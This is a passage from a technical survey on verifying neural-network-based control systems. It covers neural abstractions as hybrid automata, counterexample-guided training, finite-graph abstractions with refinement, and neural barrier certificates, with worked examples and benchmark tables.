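Take any trajectory x(t) of the plant that stays in X, and let d′(t) = ẋ(t) − N(x(t)). This is the disturbance the abstraction needs at each moment to follow the plant exactly. Since ẋ = f(x) + d,

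‖d′‖ = ‖f(x) − N(x) + d‖ ≤ (ε − δ) + δ = ε.

The abstraction allows every disturbance up to ε, so x(t) is also one of its trajectories. If no trajectory of the abstraction reaches an unsafe state, then no trajectory of the plant does either. As with any overapproximation, the abstraction may reach an unsafe state even if the plant never does.

The argument doesn't use any derivative of f, so it still holds with the square root. But if a contact force makes f jump by J, ε has to be at least J/2, as for the learned models.

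If the plant has a neural controller, N takes the command as an extra input. The controller holds each command for one period, so the tool can treat the command as a state variable that stays constant until the next update. It can then compute the new command with the methods of the previous section.

### A two-neuron abstraction

Take f(x) = x² on [−1, 1] without any disturbance, and the network

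N(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.125 = |x| − 0.125.

The difference f(x) − N(x) equals (|x| − 0.5)² − 0.125. It is 0.125 at −1, 0 and 1, and −0.125 at ±0.5, so N is a valid abstraction with ε = 0.125.

For positive x only the first neuron is on, and for negative x only the second. In both cases the network is a straight line, so ẋ = x² turns into two simpler equations:

right mode, 0 ≤ x ≤ 1:  ẋ = x − 0.125 + d
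left mode, −1 ≤ x ≤ 0:  ẋ = −x − 0.125 + d

with |d| ≤ 0.125 in both. The system can switch modes at x = 0, and x keeps its value when it does. Such a model is called a hybrid automaton. It has finitely many modes, each with its own region and differential equation, and rules for switching between them.

Suppose the state starts at 0.4 and we want to bound it after 0.8 seconds. In the right mode, ẋ lies between x − 0.25 and x. The fastest growth leads to 0.4·e^0.8 = 0.89 and the slowest to 0.58. The exact solution, 0.4/(1 − 0.4t), gives 0.59. The abstraction proves the system safe if the safety limit is 0.9, but raises a false alarm if the limit is 0.8, since its upper bound exceeds 0.8 while the exact solution stays below it.

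Four straight pieces remove the alarm. The network

N(x) = 0.5·|x| + ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(−x − 0.5) − 0.03125

has an error of at most 0.03125, and the state after 0.8 seconds then lies between 0.54 and 0.62. The automaton now has four modes instead of two.

Both calculations stay inside [−1, 1], and the guarantee holds only there. The real state reaches 1 after 1.5 seconds and tends to infinity as t approaches 2.5 seconds, but the two-neuron network's output grows only linearly beyond x = 1, and at x = 2 it is 1.875 instead of 4. A tool therefore has to check that the reachable set stays inside X and count any exit as a possible failure.

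### From ReLU patterns to modes

The same construction works for larger networks. With one hidden layer, the network is

N(x) = W₂·ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where W₁ and W₂ hold the weights and b₁ and b₂ the constants. Each neuron switches on or off along a flat boundary, which is a line if there are two state variables and a plane if there are three. Together these boundaries cut X into polyhedra, and the on-off pattern is the same throughout each polyhedron. Let C be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. In that polyhedron, the abstraction becomes

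ẋ = Ax + b + d  with  A = W₂CW₁,  b = W₂Cb₁ + b₂  and  ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

The right-hand side is affine (linear plus a constant). Deeper networks have one such matrix C per layer and also give an affine equation in every polyhedron.

A network with two layers of 14 neurons has 2²⁸ (about 268 million) possible patterns, but in one of Abate and colleagues' tests such a network had only 12 regions. Their program finds the regions by going through the neurons one by one. It uses linear programs to check whether each neuron's boundary crosses the current region, and splits the region only if it does.

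The program allows a switch between any two modes whose regions share at least a corner. Some of these switches can never happen, but allowing them only adds behaviours, so the method stays sound. SpaceEx, a tool built for automata with affine dynamics, then computes the reachable set. According to Abate and colleagues, such tools are designed for models that rarely have more than about a hundred modes.

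### The counterexample-guided loop

Abate and colleagues find the network by alternating between training and proof, a method called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis:

1. A training program fits N to values of f at a finite sample of points by reducing the average error.
2. A solver called dReal searches all of X for a point where ‖f(x) − N(x)‖ is greater than ε − δ.
3. If it finds one, the program adds this point and some others nearby to the sample, and training resumes. If dReal proves that no such point exists, the abstraction is finished.

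dReal is an SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories"), a type of program that looks for numbers that satisfy a formula or proves that there are none. It can handle roots, sines and exponentials. The average error is a convenient target for training, and the solver makes up for its weakness by finding the places where a good average hides a large error.

In the x² example, suppose the engineer asks for ε = 0.1 while the network is still |x| − 0.125. The solver can return x = 0, where f is 0 and N is −0.125. The program adds the point and trains again, but no network with two straight pieces can meet this ε. The best straight line for x² on an interval of width w has an error of w²/8, and at least one of two pieces on [−1, 1] has a width of 1 or more, so the error is at least 0.125. Three equal pieces reduce it to 0.056. If the loop keeps returning counterexamples, the engineer needs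 a larger network or a looser ε.

The user can also let the program choose ε, in which case it adds a margin to the largest error in the sample and tries to prove that bound. Abate and colleagues tested each network size ten times, with a limit of five minutes per proof attempt. Most sizes reached an error of 0.5 or less every time. The exception was a system with the term sin(e^(y³+1)), for which a ten-neuron network succeeded in only five runs.

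### The comparison with Flow*

Flow* is an established tool that computes reachable sets with Taylor models, the polynomials with remainders from the previous section. Abate and colleagues tested Flow* and the neural abstraction on the same six safety questions. The table shows computing times in seconds. The total for the neural abstraction includes training and translation into an automaton.

| System | State variables | Modes | Flow* | Neural abstraction, total | Proof of ε | Reachable set |
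|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 2 | 8 | 1.3 | 215 | 194 | 1.8 |
| Steam governor | 3 | 29 | 62 | 219 | 177 | 0.5 |
| Exponential | 2 | 12 | no proof after 1,034 | 308 | 278 | 3.3 |
| Water tank | 1 | 6 | no result | 49 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Square root | 2 | 12 | no result | 19 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Cube root | 2 | 32 | no result | 59 | 15 | 5.1 |

Flow* is far faster on the jet engine and the steam governor, whose equations are smooth and fairly simple. It can't handle the last three systems because their derivatives are unbounded at zero. On the exponential system, which contains the nested sine mentioned above, Flow*'s error bounds grew uncontrollably before the end of the time horizon, even with polynomials of order 30. The neural abstraction used only straight pieces and proved all six systems safe.

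For the smooth systems, the proof of ε takes most of the time, but it is needed only once per plant, and the abstraction can then be reused for questions about other starting states. If every question about the steam governor took as long as the first, the neural abstraction would take less total time than Flow* from the fourth question on. On the jet engine it would always take longer, because the last step alone takes more time than Flow* needs for the whole problem. Six systems with at most three variables are a narrow basis for a general comparison.

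Replacing a nonlinear plant with a hybrid automaton is an older idea. The usual method covers X with a mesh of triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and uses a linear approximation in each. For the jet engine, Abate and colleagues report an error bound of 1.33 for a mesh of 8 triangles and an average bound of 0.11 for networks with about 9 regions. This comparison overstates the network's advantage because the mesh bound comes from a general formula. If the 8 triangles come from cutting four squares in half, we calculate that their actual error is about 0.56, which still makes the network about five times as accurate. All of the jet engine's curvature is in one variable, and training can place the region boundaries accordingly. A regular mesh also cuts along the other variable, which does not reduce the error.

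### Faster proofs with local straight-line models

The proof of ε limits the network's size, because dReal must handle the nonlinear terms of f and all the network's neurons in one formula. Mathiesen and colleagues handle f and the network separately. They divide X into boxes and enclose f in each box between two parallel flat surfaces, so a tool that checks networks against linear conditions can complete the proof.

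For a box with centre c, the first-order Taylor model is

f(x) = f(c) + J(c)(x − c) + r,  r ∈ R,

where J(c) contains the slopes of f at the centre and the remainder set R contains everything that the straight-line part misses. If no second derivative of f exceeds M in a one-dimensional box of half-width h, the remainder is at most M·h²/2. For every output, the program asks the network verifier Marabou two questions: can f's upper limit exceed N by ε or more anywhere in the box, and can N exceed f's lower limit by ε or more? If both answers are no, N is within ε of f throughout the box.

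If Marabou finds a point x, the program computes the actual error at x. If that error exceeds ε, x is a real counterexample. Otherwise the remainder caused a false alarm, and the program cuts the box in half and tries again. It also cuts any box whose remainder is wider than ε, without checking the network first.

In the example of x² and the two-neuron network N, the error tolerance is ε = 0.15. On the whole interval [−1, 1], the slope at the centre is 0 and the remainder is [0, 1], which is much too wide. On [0, 1], the model is x − 0.25 with a remainder of [0, 0.25], which is still too wide. On [0, 0.5], the model is 0.5x − 0.0625 with a remainder of [0, 0.0625]. N then exceeds the lower limit by up to 0.1875, at x = 0.5, which is more than ε. This is a false alarm, because the actual error at x = 0.5 is only 0.125. After [0, 0.5] is split once more, the proof succeeds on both halves.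 The entire interval [−1, 1] takes eight boxes of width 0.25.

With ε = 0.13, the same procedure needs twelve boxes. The additional cuts are all next to ±0.5, where the true error is 0.125, which leaves only 0.005 for the remainder. Certifying a bound slightly above the network's worst error therefore takes less computation than certifying the best possible bound.

When a box has several variables, the program chooses which one to cut by moving the centre a little along each axis and measuring how far f departs from the straight-line model. Variables that enter f only linearly need few cuts or none. Since the boxes are independent, many processors can work on them at once.

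The square root needs care because its second derivative is unbounded at 0. Mathiesen and colleagues use the fact that the function is concave, so the error of the straight-line model is largest at an end of the box. On [0, h], this gives a remainder of at most √(h/8). This bound shrinks with h more slowly than it would for a smooth function, but h = 0.007 is small enough to keep the remainder below 0.03.

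The table compares how long the two methods took to prove ε for given networks. dReal had a limit of one hour.

| System | Hidden layers | Local linear models | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1 × 12 | 0.02 s | 0.02 s |
| Water tank | 3 × 64 | 0.56 s | 459 s |
| Jet engine | 10 and 16 | 4.4 s | 27 s |
| Jet engine | 3 × 64 | 19 s | over an hour |
| Steam governor | 1 × 12 | 0.18 s | 39 s |
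| Steam governor | 3 × 64 | 69 s | over an hour |
| Spacecraft with low thrust | 3 × 64 | 95 s | over an hour |

The spacecraft's seven dimensions are five state variables and two commands, the size and the angle of the thrust. Mathiesen and colleagues state the tolerance for the other systems but not for this one, so it is hard to judge how demanding the proof was. Their water tank starts at a level of 0.1, which excludes the nearly empty tank that Flow* could not handle. But two of their other systems include a root at zero, and the method certified them in 2 and 12 seconds with the large networks.

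With larger networks, the bound ε fell from 0.097 to 0.007 for the water tank and from 0.039 to 0.012 for the jet engine. But these times cover only the proof of ε, and someone still has to compute the reachable set. A single layer of 64 neurons can divide a plane into up to 2,081 regions, far more than the hundred or so modes that automaton tools usually handle. The new method removes the bottleneck in proving ε, but computing the reachable set may become the next one.

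### The Koopman and compression tests

Mathiesen and colleagues also applied their method to the Koopman model mentioned earlier, which had errors above 0.1 despite a mean squared error of 0.002. The plant was a simple system with one squared term and a known exact solution. The network had to predict the next 50 steps from a starting state in a square of side 1. The researchers trained it on 10,500 trajectories and set the tolerance for the proof at 0.1.

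In under three minutes, the program certified 99.03% of the square and found 29 counterexamples. These come from only two starting states, both near a corner of the square, where training data are often sparse. One starting state can produce several counterexamples because the program counts every wrong output separately, and a prediction that goes wrong at one step usually stays wrong for several more.

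All starting states with an error above 0.1 must lie in the remaining 0.97% of the square. Some states there probably have an error within 0.1, since the program rejects a whole box as soon as it finds one genuine counterexample. This result is more useful than the single counterexample that an SMT solver returns, because an engineer can forbid the uncertified part, train the network further near that corner, or allow a larger ε there.

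In the compression test, the "plant" was itself a neural network. Mathiesen and colleagues trained a network with 4.2 million parameters to predict the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system with three variables, 0.02 seconds ahead. They trained a second network, with 67,000 parameters, to imitate the large one. ReLU networks have kinks and therefore no second derivatives, so the program enclosed the large network between linear bounds from CROWN, the backward bound propagation described in the previous section. With ε = 0.6, the proof took 89 hours and used about 3.5 million boxes.

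Each variable has a range of 60, so the tolerance of 0.6 is 1% of the range, which is too coarse for a long prediction. Even if the system didn't amplify errors, the error could reach 30, half the range, after 50 steps, or one second. The proof also doesn't bound the small network's error relative to the Lorenz system, because it compares only the two networks. If someone proved that the large network is within ε₁ of the true dynamics, the small one would be within ε₁ + 0.6.

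### Coarse and fine abstractions

A smaller ε means fewer spurious behaviours but usually more pieces. The error of a straight piece scales with the square of its width, so reducing ε to a quarter takes about twice as many pieces along every curved variable. This doubles the number of modes with one such variable and multiplies it by 64 with six.

*On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate, 2023) compares three kinds of network. A network whose last hidden layer uses step functions has a constant output in each region, so the state moves at a constant velocity there, apart from the disturbance. ReLU networks give the affine pieces discussed so far. Sigmoid networks are smooth and have no regions, so they give a single nonlinear equation, which Flow* can analyse even if the original was too irregular for it.

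The table gives averages over ten runs. The error bound is the sum of the bounds for the separate variables, and the reachable sets cover one second.

| System | Network | Error bound | Modes | Reachable set | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube root, 2 variables | step | 1.97 | 73 | 16 s | 33 s |
| | ReLU | 0.12 | 24 | 4.4 s | 86 s |
| | sigmoid | 0.08 | 1 | 266 s | 368 s |
| Water tank, 4 variables | step | 2.57 | 1.5 | 16 s | 232 s |
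| | ReLU | 0.80 | 8 | 0.1 s | 21 s |
| | sigmoid | 0.35 | 1 | 30 s | 133 s |
| Learned model, 2 variables | step | 1.83 | 63 | 1.6 s | 70 s |
| | ReLU | 0.20 | 6 | 0.04 s | 18 s |
| | sigmoid | 0.20 | 1 | 77 s | 127 s |

On average, the coarsest abstraction, which uses step functions, was the quickest to analyse in only two of the four systems with one or two variables, although Edwards and colleagues say that it is generally the quickest for small systems. In the other two, both shown in the table, the reachable set took longer to compute with step functions than with ReLU pieces. A large ε makes the reachable set spread quickly into many modes, and the tool has to follow each of them.

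The step-function networks were also poorly trained. A step function has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so ordinary training, which follows the slope, doesn't work. Edwards and colleagues instead used a slower search method and gave it little time. By our calculation, the best single constant velocity for the four-variable tank's entire region would have an error bound of 2.0, lower than the networks' average of 2.57. The results are therefore better evidence about this training method than about how accurate such abstractions could be.

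ReLU networks look like the best default in these data. Sigmoid networks have the smallest errors and need the fewest neurons, but Flow* takes minutes to analyze them, while SpaceEx takes seconds on piecewise-affine ReLU abstractions of the same equations. However, Edwards and colleagues didn't test any safety properties, and a property with a narrow margin might need the sigmoid network's precision.

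Once the regions are known, the solver can also make an existing abstraction more precise by proving a separate error bound for each region. The single bound ε has to cover the largest error anywhere in X, but most regions have a smaller error. With ReLU networks for the cube-root system, the separate bounds reduced the average bound from 0.14 to 0.07 and added only two seconds to the proof. The reachable-set computation succeeded in six of ten runs instead of three.

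The learned model in the table is a neural differential equation with three hidden layers, which Edwards and colleagues trained on data from another system. Flow* took 205 seconds to analyse it directly. Building a ReLU abstraction and analysing that instead took about 18 seconds in total. A designer can thus use a large network to fit the data and a small one for the proof.

### When f is only an estimate

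So far, f has been a formula or another network that a program can evaluate and bound anywhere. For a real robot, f usually comes from measurements. The proof then covers the robot only if the disturbance also includes the difference between f and the robot's actual dynamics.

The bound δ in the definition at the start of this section accounts for that difference. Suppose an engineer has identified the model ẋ = x² + w with |w| ≤ 0.05. The two-neuron network then needs ε = 0.125 + 0.05 = 0.175. This still assumes that the plant stays within the identified bound on w, but the neural abstraction adds no further assumption.

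Without a formula, Lipschitz constants can fill the gaps between measurements, as they did between the sample points for ReachNN's polynomial. *Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2024) proves a bound that, in simplified form, is

‖f(x) − N(x)‖ ≤ c + e + (K + γ)·r for every x in X.

Here c is the largest measurement error, e the network's largest error on the samples, and r the greatest distance from any state to its nearest sample. K and γ are the Lipschitz constants of f and N. For x² and the two-neuron network, K = 2 and γ = 1. With exact samples 0.01 apart, r is 0.005, and the bound is 0.125 + 3·0.005 = 0.14. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) uses the same argument on a regular grid, where r is half the diagonal of a cell.

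A program can compute γ from the weights, but K is a property of the unknown plant, so someone has to know or assume it. A steep network also makes the bound worse, but *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) proves that some network can approximate f to any desired accuracy while being hardly steeper than f itself. Like the universal approximation theorem, this result doesn't guarantee that training will find such a network.

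If K is unknown, it can be estimated from data, but the guarantee then becomes probabilistic. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) estimates a Lipschitz constant for the error f − N and uses it to find a "trusted domain" in which the learned model is accurate to within ε. The planner then keeps the robot inside that domain. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* points out that guarantees from random samples are probabilistic even if the plant is deterministic.

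A third option is to treat the learned model as if it were the plant. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) does this for tasks such as pushing a T-shaped object across a table, for which good equations are hard to write down. Their program computes reachable sets fast enough to use while the robot is planning, and they tested it on systems with up to 72 dimensions. They also penalize large reachable sets during training to make the finished model easier to verify.

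The computed sets are sound for the learned model. Shen and Chou account for sensing and modelling errors by starting each prediction from a small box around the measured state. But a modelling error acts again at every predicted step, so the initial box must be large enough to cover its effect over the whole horizon. Frequent replanning helps because each new plan starts from a fresh measurement, but it doesn't prove that the box is large enough to cover how the real object moves when the robot pushes it.

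## Finite abstractions, refinement and proof certificates

A neural abstraction simplifies the equations but keeps the state continuous, so a tool still has to compute reachable sets over time. A finite abstraction also removes the continuous state by dividing the state space into finitely many cells and recording only which cell the state is in. The result is a finite graph, which a program can search completely even if the safety question has no time limit.

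### From states to a graph

Write the closed loop as x⁺ = f(x), with the neural controller already inside f. A tool builds the graph in three steps:

1. It cuts the region X into cells that don't overlap.
2. It draws an edge from cell Y to cell Y′ if some state in Y has its next state in Y′.
3. It marks every cell that contains an initial state as initial and every cell that contains an unsafe state as unsafe.

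The tool computes an enclosure of the next states of each cell, for example with the bounding methods for neural controllers described earlier. It then draws an edge from that cell to every cell the enclosure touches. Soundness requires that no edge be missing, but it allows unnecessary ones. All states outside X share one cell, which the tool treats as unsafe.

A program called a model checker then searches for a path from an initial cell to an unsafe one. It starts with the initial cells, adds all their successors, then the successors of those, and stops when nothing new appears. The search always ends because there are finitely many cells and none is added twice. Model checkers can also check requirements about order, such as "after every delivery, the robot returns to its charger".

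The graph is sound because of a simulation relation, which links the plant's states to the graph's cells. It is a set R of pairs (x, Y) with three properties:

- Every initial state x has a pair (x, Y) in R with an initial cell Y.
- If (x, Y) is in R and the plant moves from x to x′, the graph has an edge from Y to some Y′ with (x′, Y′) in R.
- If (x, Y) is in R and x is unsafe, then Y is unsafe.

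Here R contains (x, Y) whenever x lies in Y, and the rule for drawing edges guarantees the second property. If a real trajectory reached an unsafe state after k steps, applying that property k times would give a path of k edges to an unsafe cell. So if the model checker finds no such path, the trajectory doesn't exist.

A path in the graph need not match any trajectory of the system, because one state in a cell may account for the edge that leads in and a different state for the edge that leads out. At the extreme, a graph with a single cell allows every trajectory, as Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer (2025) note in *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits*. For most plants, the graph is only an overapproximation, but Alur, Henzinger and colleagues (2000), in *Discrete abstractions of hybrid systems*, identify classes of hybrid systems for which a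 purely discrete model preserves every property that a temporal logic can express.

### One refinement by hand

In this example, the plant x⁺ = 1.5x starts anywhere in [0, 0.1]. The abstraction has the cells [0, 1), [1, 2) and [2, 3), and the last is unsafe. The question is whether the plant can reach the unsafe cell within two steps.

States in [0, 1) move to [0, 1.5), so this cell has an edge to itself and one to [1, 2). States in [1, 2) move to [1.5, 3), so that cell has an edge to itself and one to [2, 3). The graph therefore contains the path

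[0, 1) → [1, 2) → [2, 3),

which is unsafe. The real state gets no further than 0.1 · 1.5² = 0.225. The path is spurious because its first edge comes from states above 2/3, and the plant starts far below them.

Now split the first cell at 0.5. States in [0, 0.5) move to [0, 0.75), which doesn't touch [1, 2). The shortest path to the unsafe cell is now

[0, 0.5) → [0.5, 1) → [1, 2) → [2, 3).

It takes three steps, so the two-step question is settled and the plant is safe.

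### Counterexample-guided refinement

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement automates this procedure. A program model-checks a coarse graph. If it finds an unsafe path, it follows the real initial states along the path to see whether any can complete it. If some can, the failure is real. If none can, the program splits the cell where the path breaks and searches again. In the example, [0, 0.1] moves to [0, 0.15], which contains no state of [1, 2), so the path breaks at its first edge.

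In *Abstraction and counterexample-guided refinement in model checking of hybrid systems*, Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues extended this method from finite-state systems to systems with continuous motion. Checking a path takes much more computation for these systems, because every edge requires enclosing the solutions of a differential equation. In *Refining Abstractions of Hybrid Systems Using Counterexample Fragments*, Fehnker, Clarke and colleagues therefore check short pieces of a path. If no trajectory can follow a piece, every path that contains it is spurious, and the program can rule them all out at once.

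For a fixed number of steps, refinement succeeds if f is continuous, the reachable states stay some distance from the unsafe ones, and the program keeps shrinking all the relevant cells. Each step then adds about one cell width to the overestimate of the reachable set. This error accumulates like the one-step errors of a learned model, but small enough cells keep the total below the distance to the unsafe states.

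Without a time limit, refinement may never end. If the same plant starts at exactly x = 0, it stays there forever. But any cell [0, w) has an edge to the next cell, because some of its states move beyond w, and from there the path continues to the unsafe cell. Splitting [0, w) makes this path longer but never removes it. Only a cell containing just the point 0 would remove it, and repeatedly halving intervals never produces one. The plant is safe without any margin, since the slightest push away from 0 would eventually make it unsafe. No splitting method can fix this problem in general, because unbounded safety is undecidable.

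### The cost of a grid

The state of a six-joint arm has twelve variables: six angles and six speeds. Dividing each axis into ten intervals gives 10¹² cells. A program that handled a million cells per second would need more than eleven days to visit them all. If the next states of a cell straddle one boundary along every axis, they touch 2¹² = 4,096 cells, so the graph could have about 4 × 10¹⁵ edges.

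Ten cells per axis is also far too coarse. For a joint that can turn full circle, each cell would cover 36 degrees, so the end of a one-metre arm could move 63 centimetres within a single cell. The graph would not distinguish an arm touching a person from one half a metre away. Halving the cell width on every axis would multiply the number of cells by 4,096.

It is natural to hope that a better partition would avoid this growth. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer treat a finite abstraction as a compressed description of the plant's trajectories and use information theory to bound how accurate it can be. In their bound, the average squared distance D between real and abstract trajectories satisfies, in simplified form,

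D ≥ C · N^(−2/n),

where N is the number of cells, n the number of state variables, and C a constant that grows with the complexity of the dynamics. To halve the typical distance, the minimum number of cells has to grow by a factor of 2ⁿ, however cleverly someone draws them. But D is an average over the whole state space. A safety proof can tolerate a very inaccurate graph in places from which the plant can't reach anything dangerous.

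### Fewer cells, and cells from data

Adaptive partitions exploit this. The toy plant, started in [0, 0.1], first becomes unsafe at the eighth step, when a state that started at 0.1 reaches 2.56. Proving it safe for seven steps takes at least 72 cells below 2 if the cells have equal width, but only eight if their boundaries are at 2, 2/1.5, 2/1.5² and so on down to 2/1.5⁷ = 0.117. This is because each cell then leads only to the next one up, except the lowest, which also leads to itself.

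*Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (2025) combines grids of different coarseness for the same reason, and proves that such an abstraction exists for any plant whose trajectories all converge towards one another. Other methods split the plant into subsystems and abstract each separately. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* describes another approach, which replaces the plant with a model that has fewer state variables and then puts a grid on that model. This approach needs a separate proved bound on the difference between the smaller model and the plant.

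**Intervals of transition probability.** If the disturbance is random, an edge can carry a probability. Let x⁺ = 1.5x + w, where w is uniformly distributed between −0.5 and 0.5. The probability that the next state is at least 1 is 0.25 from x = 0.5 and almost 1 from just below x = 1. Because this probability varies across the cell [0.5, 1), the graph stores the interval [0.25, 1]. Splitting the cell at 0.75 gives the narrower intervals [0.25, 0.625] and [0.625, 1].

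A graph whose transition probabilities are intervals is an interval Markov chain, or an interval Markov decision process if the commands have not been fixed. The model checker uses the worst value in each interval to compute an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe cell. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes two ways to account for the abstraction's error. One is to add these intervals to the graph, and the other is to leave the graph unchanged and tighten the specification, for instance by enlarging the unsafe set.

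**Edges from samples.** Engineers can also build the graph without a formula for f if they know something about its shape. Suppose they measure that 0.125 moves to 0.1875 and 0.375 to 0.5625, and they know that f has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2. Every state in [0, 0.5) is within 0.125 of one of these samples, so its next state is at most 0.5625 + 2 · 0.125 = 0.8125. This rules out an edge to [1, 2), which is all the two-step proof needed from this cell. If they know instead that a larger state always leads to a larger next state, measurements at the two ends of the cell bound the next states of everything in between. Without such knowledge, random samples give edges that are correct only with a stated confidence, as with the coverage of identified models.

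### A network that stores the graph

*Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2023) uses neural networks to reduce the memory needed to store a graph of where each command can lead from each cell. The program uses this graph to build a controller that reaches a goal and avoids obstacles. It starts with a list of the cells inside the goal, then repeatedly adds every safe cell from which some command leads only to cells already on the list, until the list stops growing. Each repetition requires looking up commands in the graph again.

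Majumdar and colleagues train one network to predict which cells the system could reach next and another to predict which cells it could have come from. For each cell and command, the first network predicts the centre and size of a box of next cells. The training data are the complete transition table, so the program can check every entry after training to find the largest error. It then enlarges every predicted box by that amount, which guarantees that no transition is missing.

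In the largest example, a car with five state variables, the table has 30.7 million combinations of cell and command. It takes up 364 gigabytes, while the two networks take up 488 kilobytes. The computers used had only 100 gigabytes of memory. Over six examples, the networks reduced the memory needed by an average factor of 131,000. But for the car, training took about 50 hours, and computing the controller took another five.

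The enlarged boxes also add edges, which makes it harder to find commands that are certain to be safe. For the car, the forward graph had 53% more edges than the original. In a second version, the network predicts the corner cells of the box, and the program stores the correct entry wherever that box would miss a cell. This takes 33 megabytes for the car but increases the number of edges by only 0.003%.

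The finished controller can also be a neural network. The program trains a network to output a permitted command for every cell, checks every output, and keeps a small table for the cells where the output is forbidden. For the car on a finer grid, the network was wrong in 0.45% of the cells, and the network and table together took up 1.5 megabytes instead of 47 gigabytes. This kind of neural controller needs no separate safety proof, because the program has already checked its command in every cell.

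However, someone still has to compute the complete table once and store it on disk. At the car's average of 12 kilobytes per entry, the arm's 10¹² cells would take about 12 petabytes for a single command. The networks also can't be more reliable than the table, which in these experiments came from sampled trajectories and is therefore correct only with a certain confidence.

### Certificates instead of graphs

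A certificate is a function of the state whose existence proves the property, so a tool doesn't need to build a graph. For safety, the usual choice is the barrier function from the first section. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, require three conditions of a differentiable function B for a system ẋ = f(x):

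B(x) > 0 for every unsafe x,
B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial x,
∇B(x) · f(x) < 0 for every x with B(x) = 0.

The product in the last line is the rate at which B changes as the system moves. A trajectory starts where B is at most zero. For it to become unsafe, B would have to rise through zero, but B is falling wherever it equals zero.

In discrete time, it is enough to replace the last condition by B(x⁺) ≤ B(x). Take the two-neuron controller with b = 1.8, so that x⁺ = −0.8x. The loop starts with |x| ≤ 1, and states with |x| > 2 are unsafe. The function

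B(x) = |x| − 1.5 = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1.5

is at most −0.5 on the initial states and above 0.5 on the unsafe ones, and it never rises because |x| shrinks by a fifth at every step. This proves the loop safe forever. The certificate is itself a network with two neurons.

A Lyapunov function proves convergence instead. It has its minimum at the target state and falls along trajectories everywhere else. For this loop, |x| is a Lyapunov function. Certificates for stochastic plants only need to fall, or at least not rise, on average. Suppose B is never negative, is at least 1 on the unsafe states and at most 0.01 on the initial ones, and never rises on average. Then the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1%.

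### Training and checking a certificate

Most programs find neural certificates with the same counterexample-guided loop that produces neural abstractions. The training program, or learner, penalises violations of the conditions on B, and the SMT solver looks for a state that violates one. In the example, the learner might propose B = |x| − 2.5. The solver could return x = 2.2, which is unsafe although B is −0.3 there. The learner then adds this state to its samples and lowers the boundary. The counterexample is a single state rather than a whole path, as in graph refinement.

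Abate describes FOSSIL, a tool that implements this loop and can train a controller together with its certificate. The solver is usually the slow part, and Kranzlmüller and colleagues avoid it by training on sets of states. They enclose the unsafe states in a zonotope, pass it through B, and penalise the lower bound of the result in the loss if it isn't positive. They treat the other conditions the same way. Since the bounds hold for whole sets, a loss of zero proves that the conditions are met.

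The third condition is the hardest, because the surface B = 0 moves whenever training changes the weights. In each round, the program splits the state space, discards the pieces where B can't be zero, and bounds ∇B · f on the rest.

The table shows average times on five of the 13 test systems. PRoTECT, another tool in the comparison, uses optimisation to search for polynomial certificates.

| System | State variables | Set-based training | FOSSIL | PRoTECT |
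|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peruffo, linear | 4 | 0.5 s | 9.9 s | 0.8 s |
| Peruffo, linear | 8 | 1.0 s | 47.7 s | 67.8 s |
| Lyapunov, polynomial | 3 | 2.1 s | 0.5 s | 16.9 s |
| Exponential | 2 | 19.0 s | 0.1 s | no result |
| Ratschan, nonpolynomial | 9 | 1.1 s | 1.6 s | no result |

Set-based training found a certificate in all ten runs on each of the 13 systems. FOSSIL did so on ten of them, and succeeded in eight of ten runs on the eight-variable system. FOSSIL was faster on four systems, and almost 200 times as fast on the exponential one, according to figures from Kranzlmüller and colleagues, although they call it consistently slower.

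Their perfect success rate also depends on choosing a suitable network for each system. In a separate test with other settings, the system's dynamics mattered more than its number of variables. The success rate on the exponential system never exceeded 90%, and the simplest network failed every time. On the four-variable linear system, the simplest network always succeeded, while deeper ones often failed.

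A nine-variable grid with ten cells per axis would have a billion cells, so a proof in about a second is an advantage, though it may not last for harder systems. Kranzlmüller and colleagues show that the time for one training round grows only polynomially with the number of state variables, but it is also proportional to the number of pieces that cover the surface B = 0. For a twelve-dimensional system this surface has eleven dimensions, and the number of pieces of a fixed small width needed to cover it would again grow exponentially with dimension. The method is fast as long as a few large pieces are enough. The test systems are also differential equations without a neural controller. Adding one would put a second network inside f, which the program would also have to bound.

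Two other papers from 2025 improve the checking step. ReLU networks have kinks where ∇B doesn't exist, so the condition on the slope needs a different form there. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* gives a necessary and sufficient condition, so its algorithm can prove a candidate valid or invalid. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* applies the bounding method behind CROWN to control barrier functions. Such functions require only that some available command keeps B from rising, and a robot can use them to correct unsafe commands as it runs.

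Even proving that a candidate certificate is wrong does not show that the plant is unsafe, since another function might work. Sometimes the same function also works under a weaker condition. Let x⁺ = 2y and y⁺ = x/4, and let the candidate function be the larger of |x| and |y|. It can double in one step, for example from (0, 1) to (2, 0), but it always halves over two steps. A k-inductive certificate allows such temporary rises if each stays below a set limit and the function is never higher after k steps than it was before them.

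### Choosing between them

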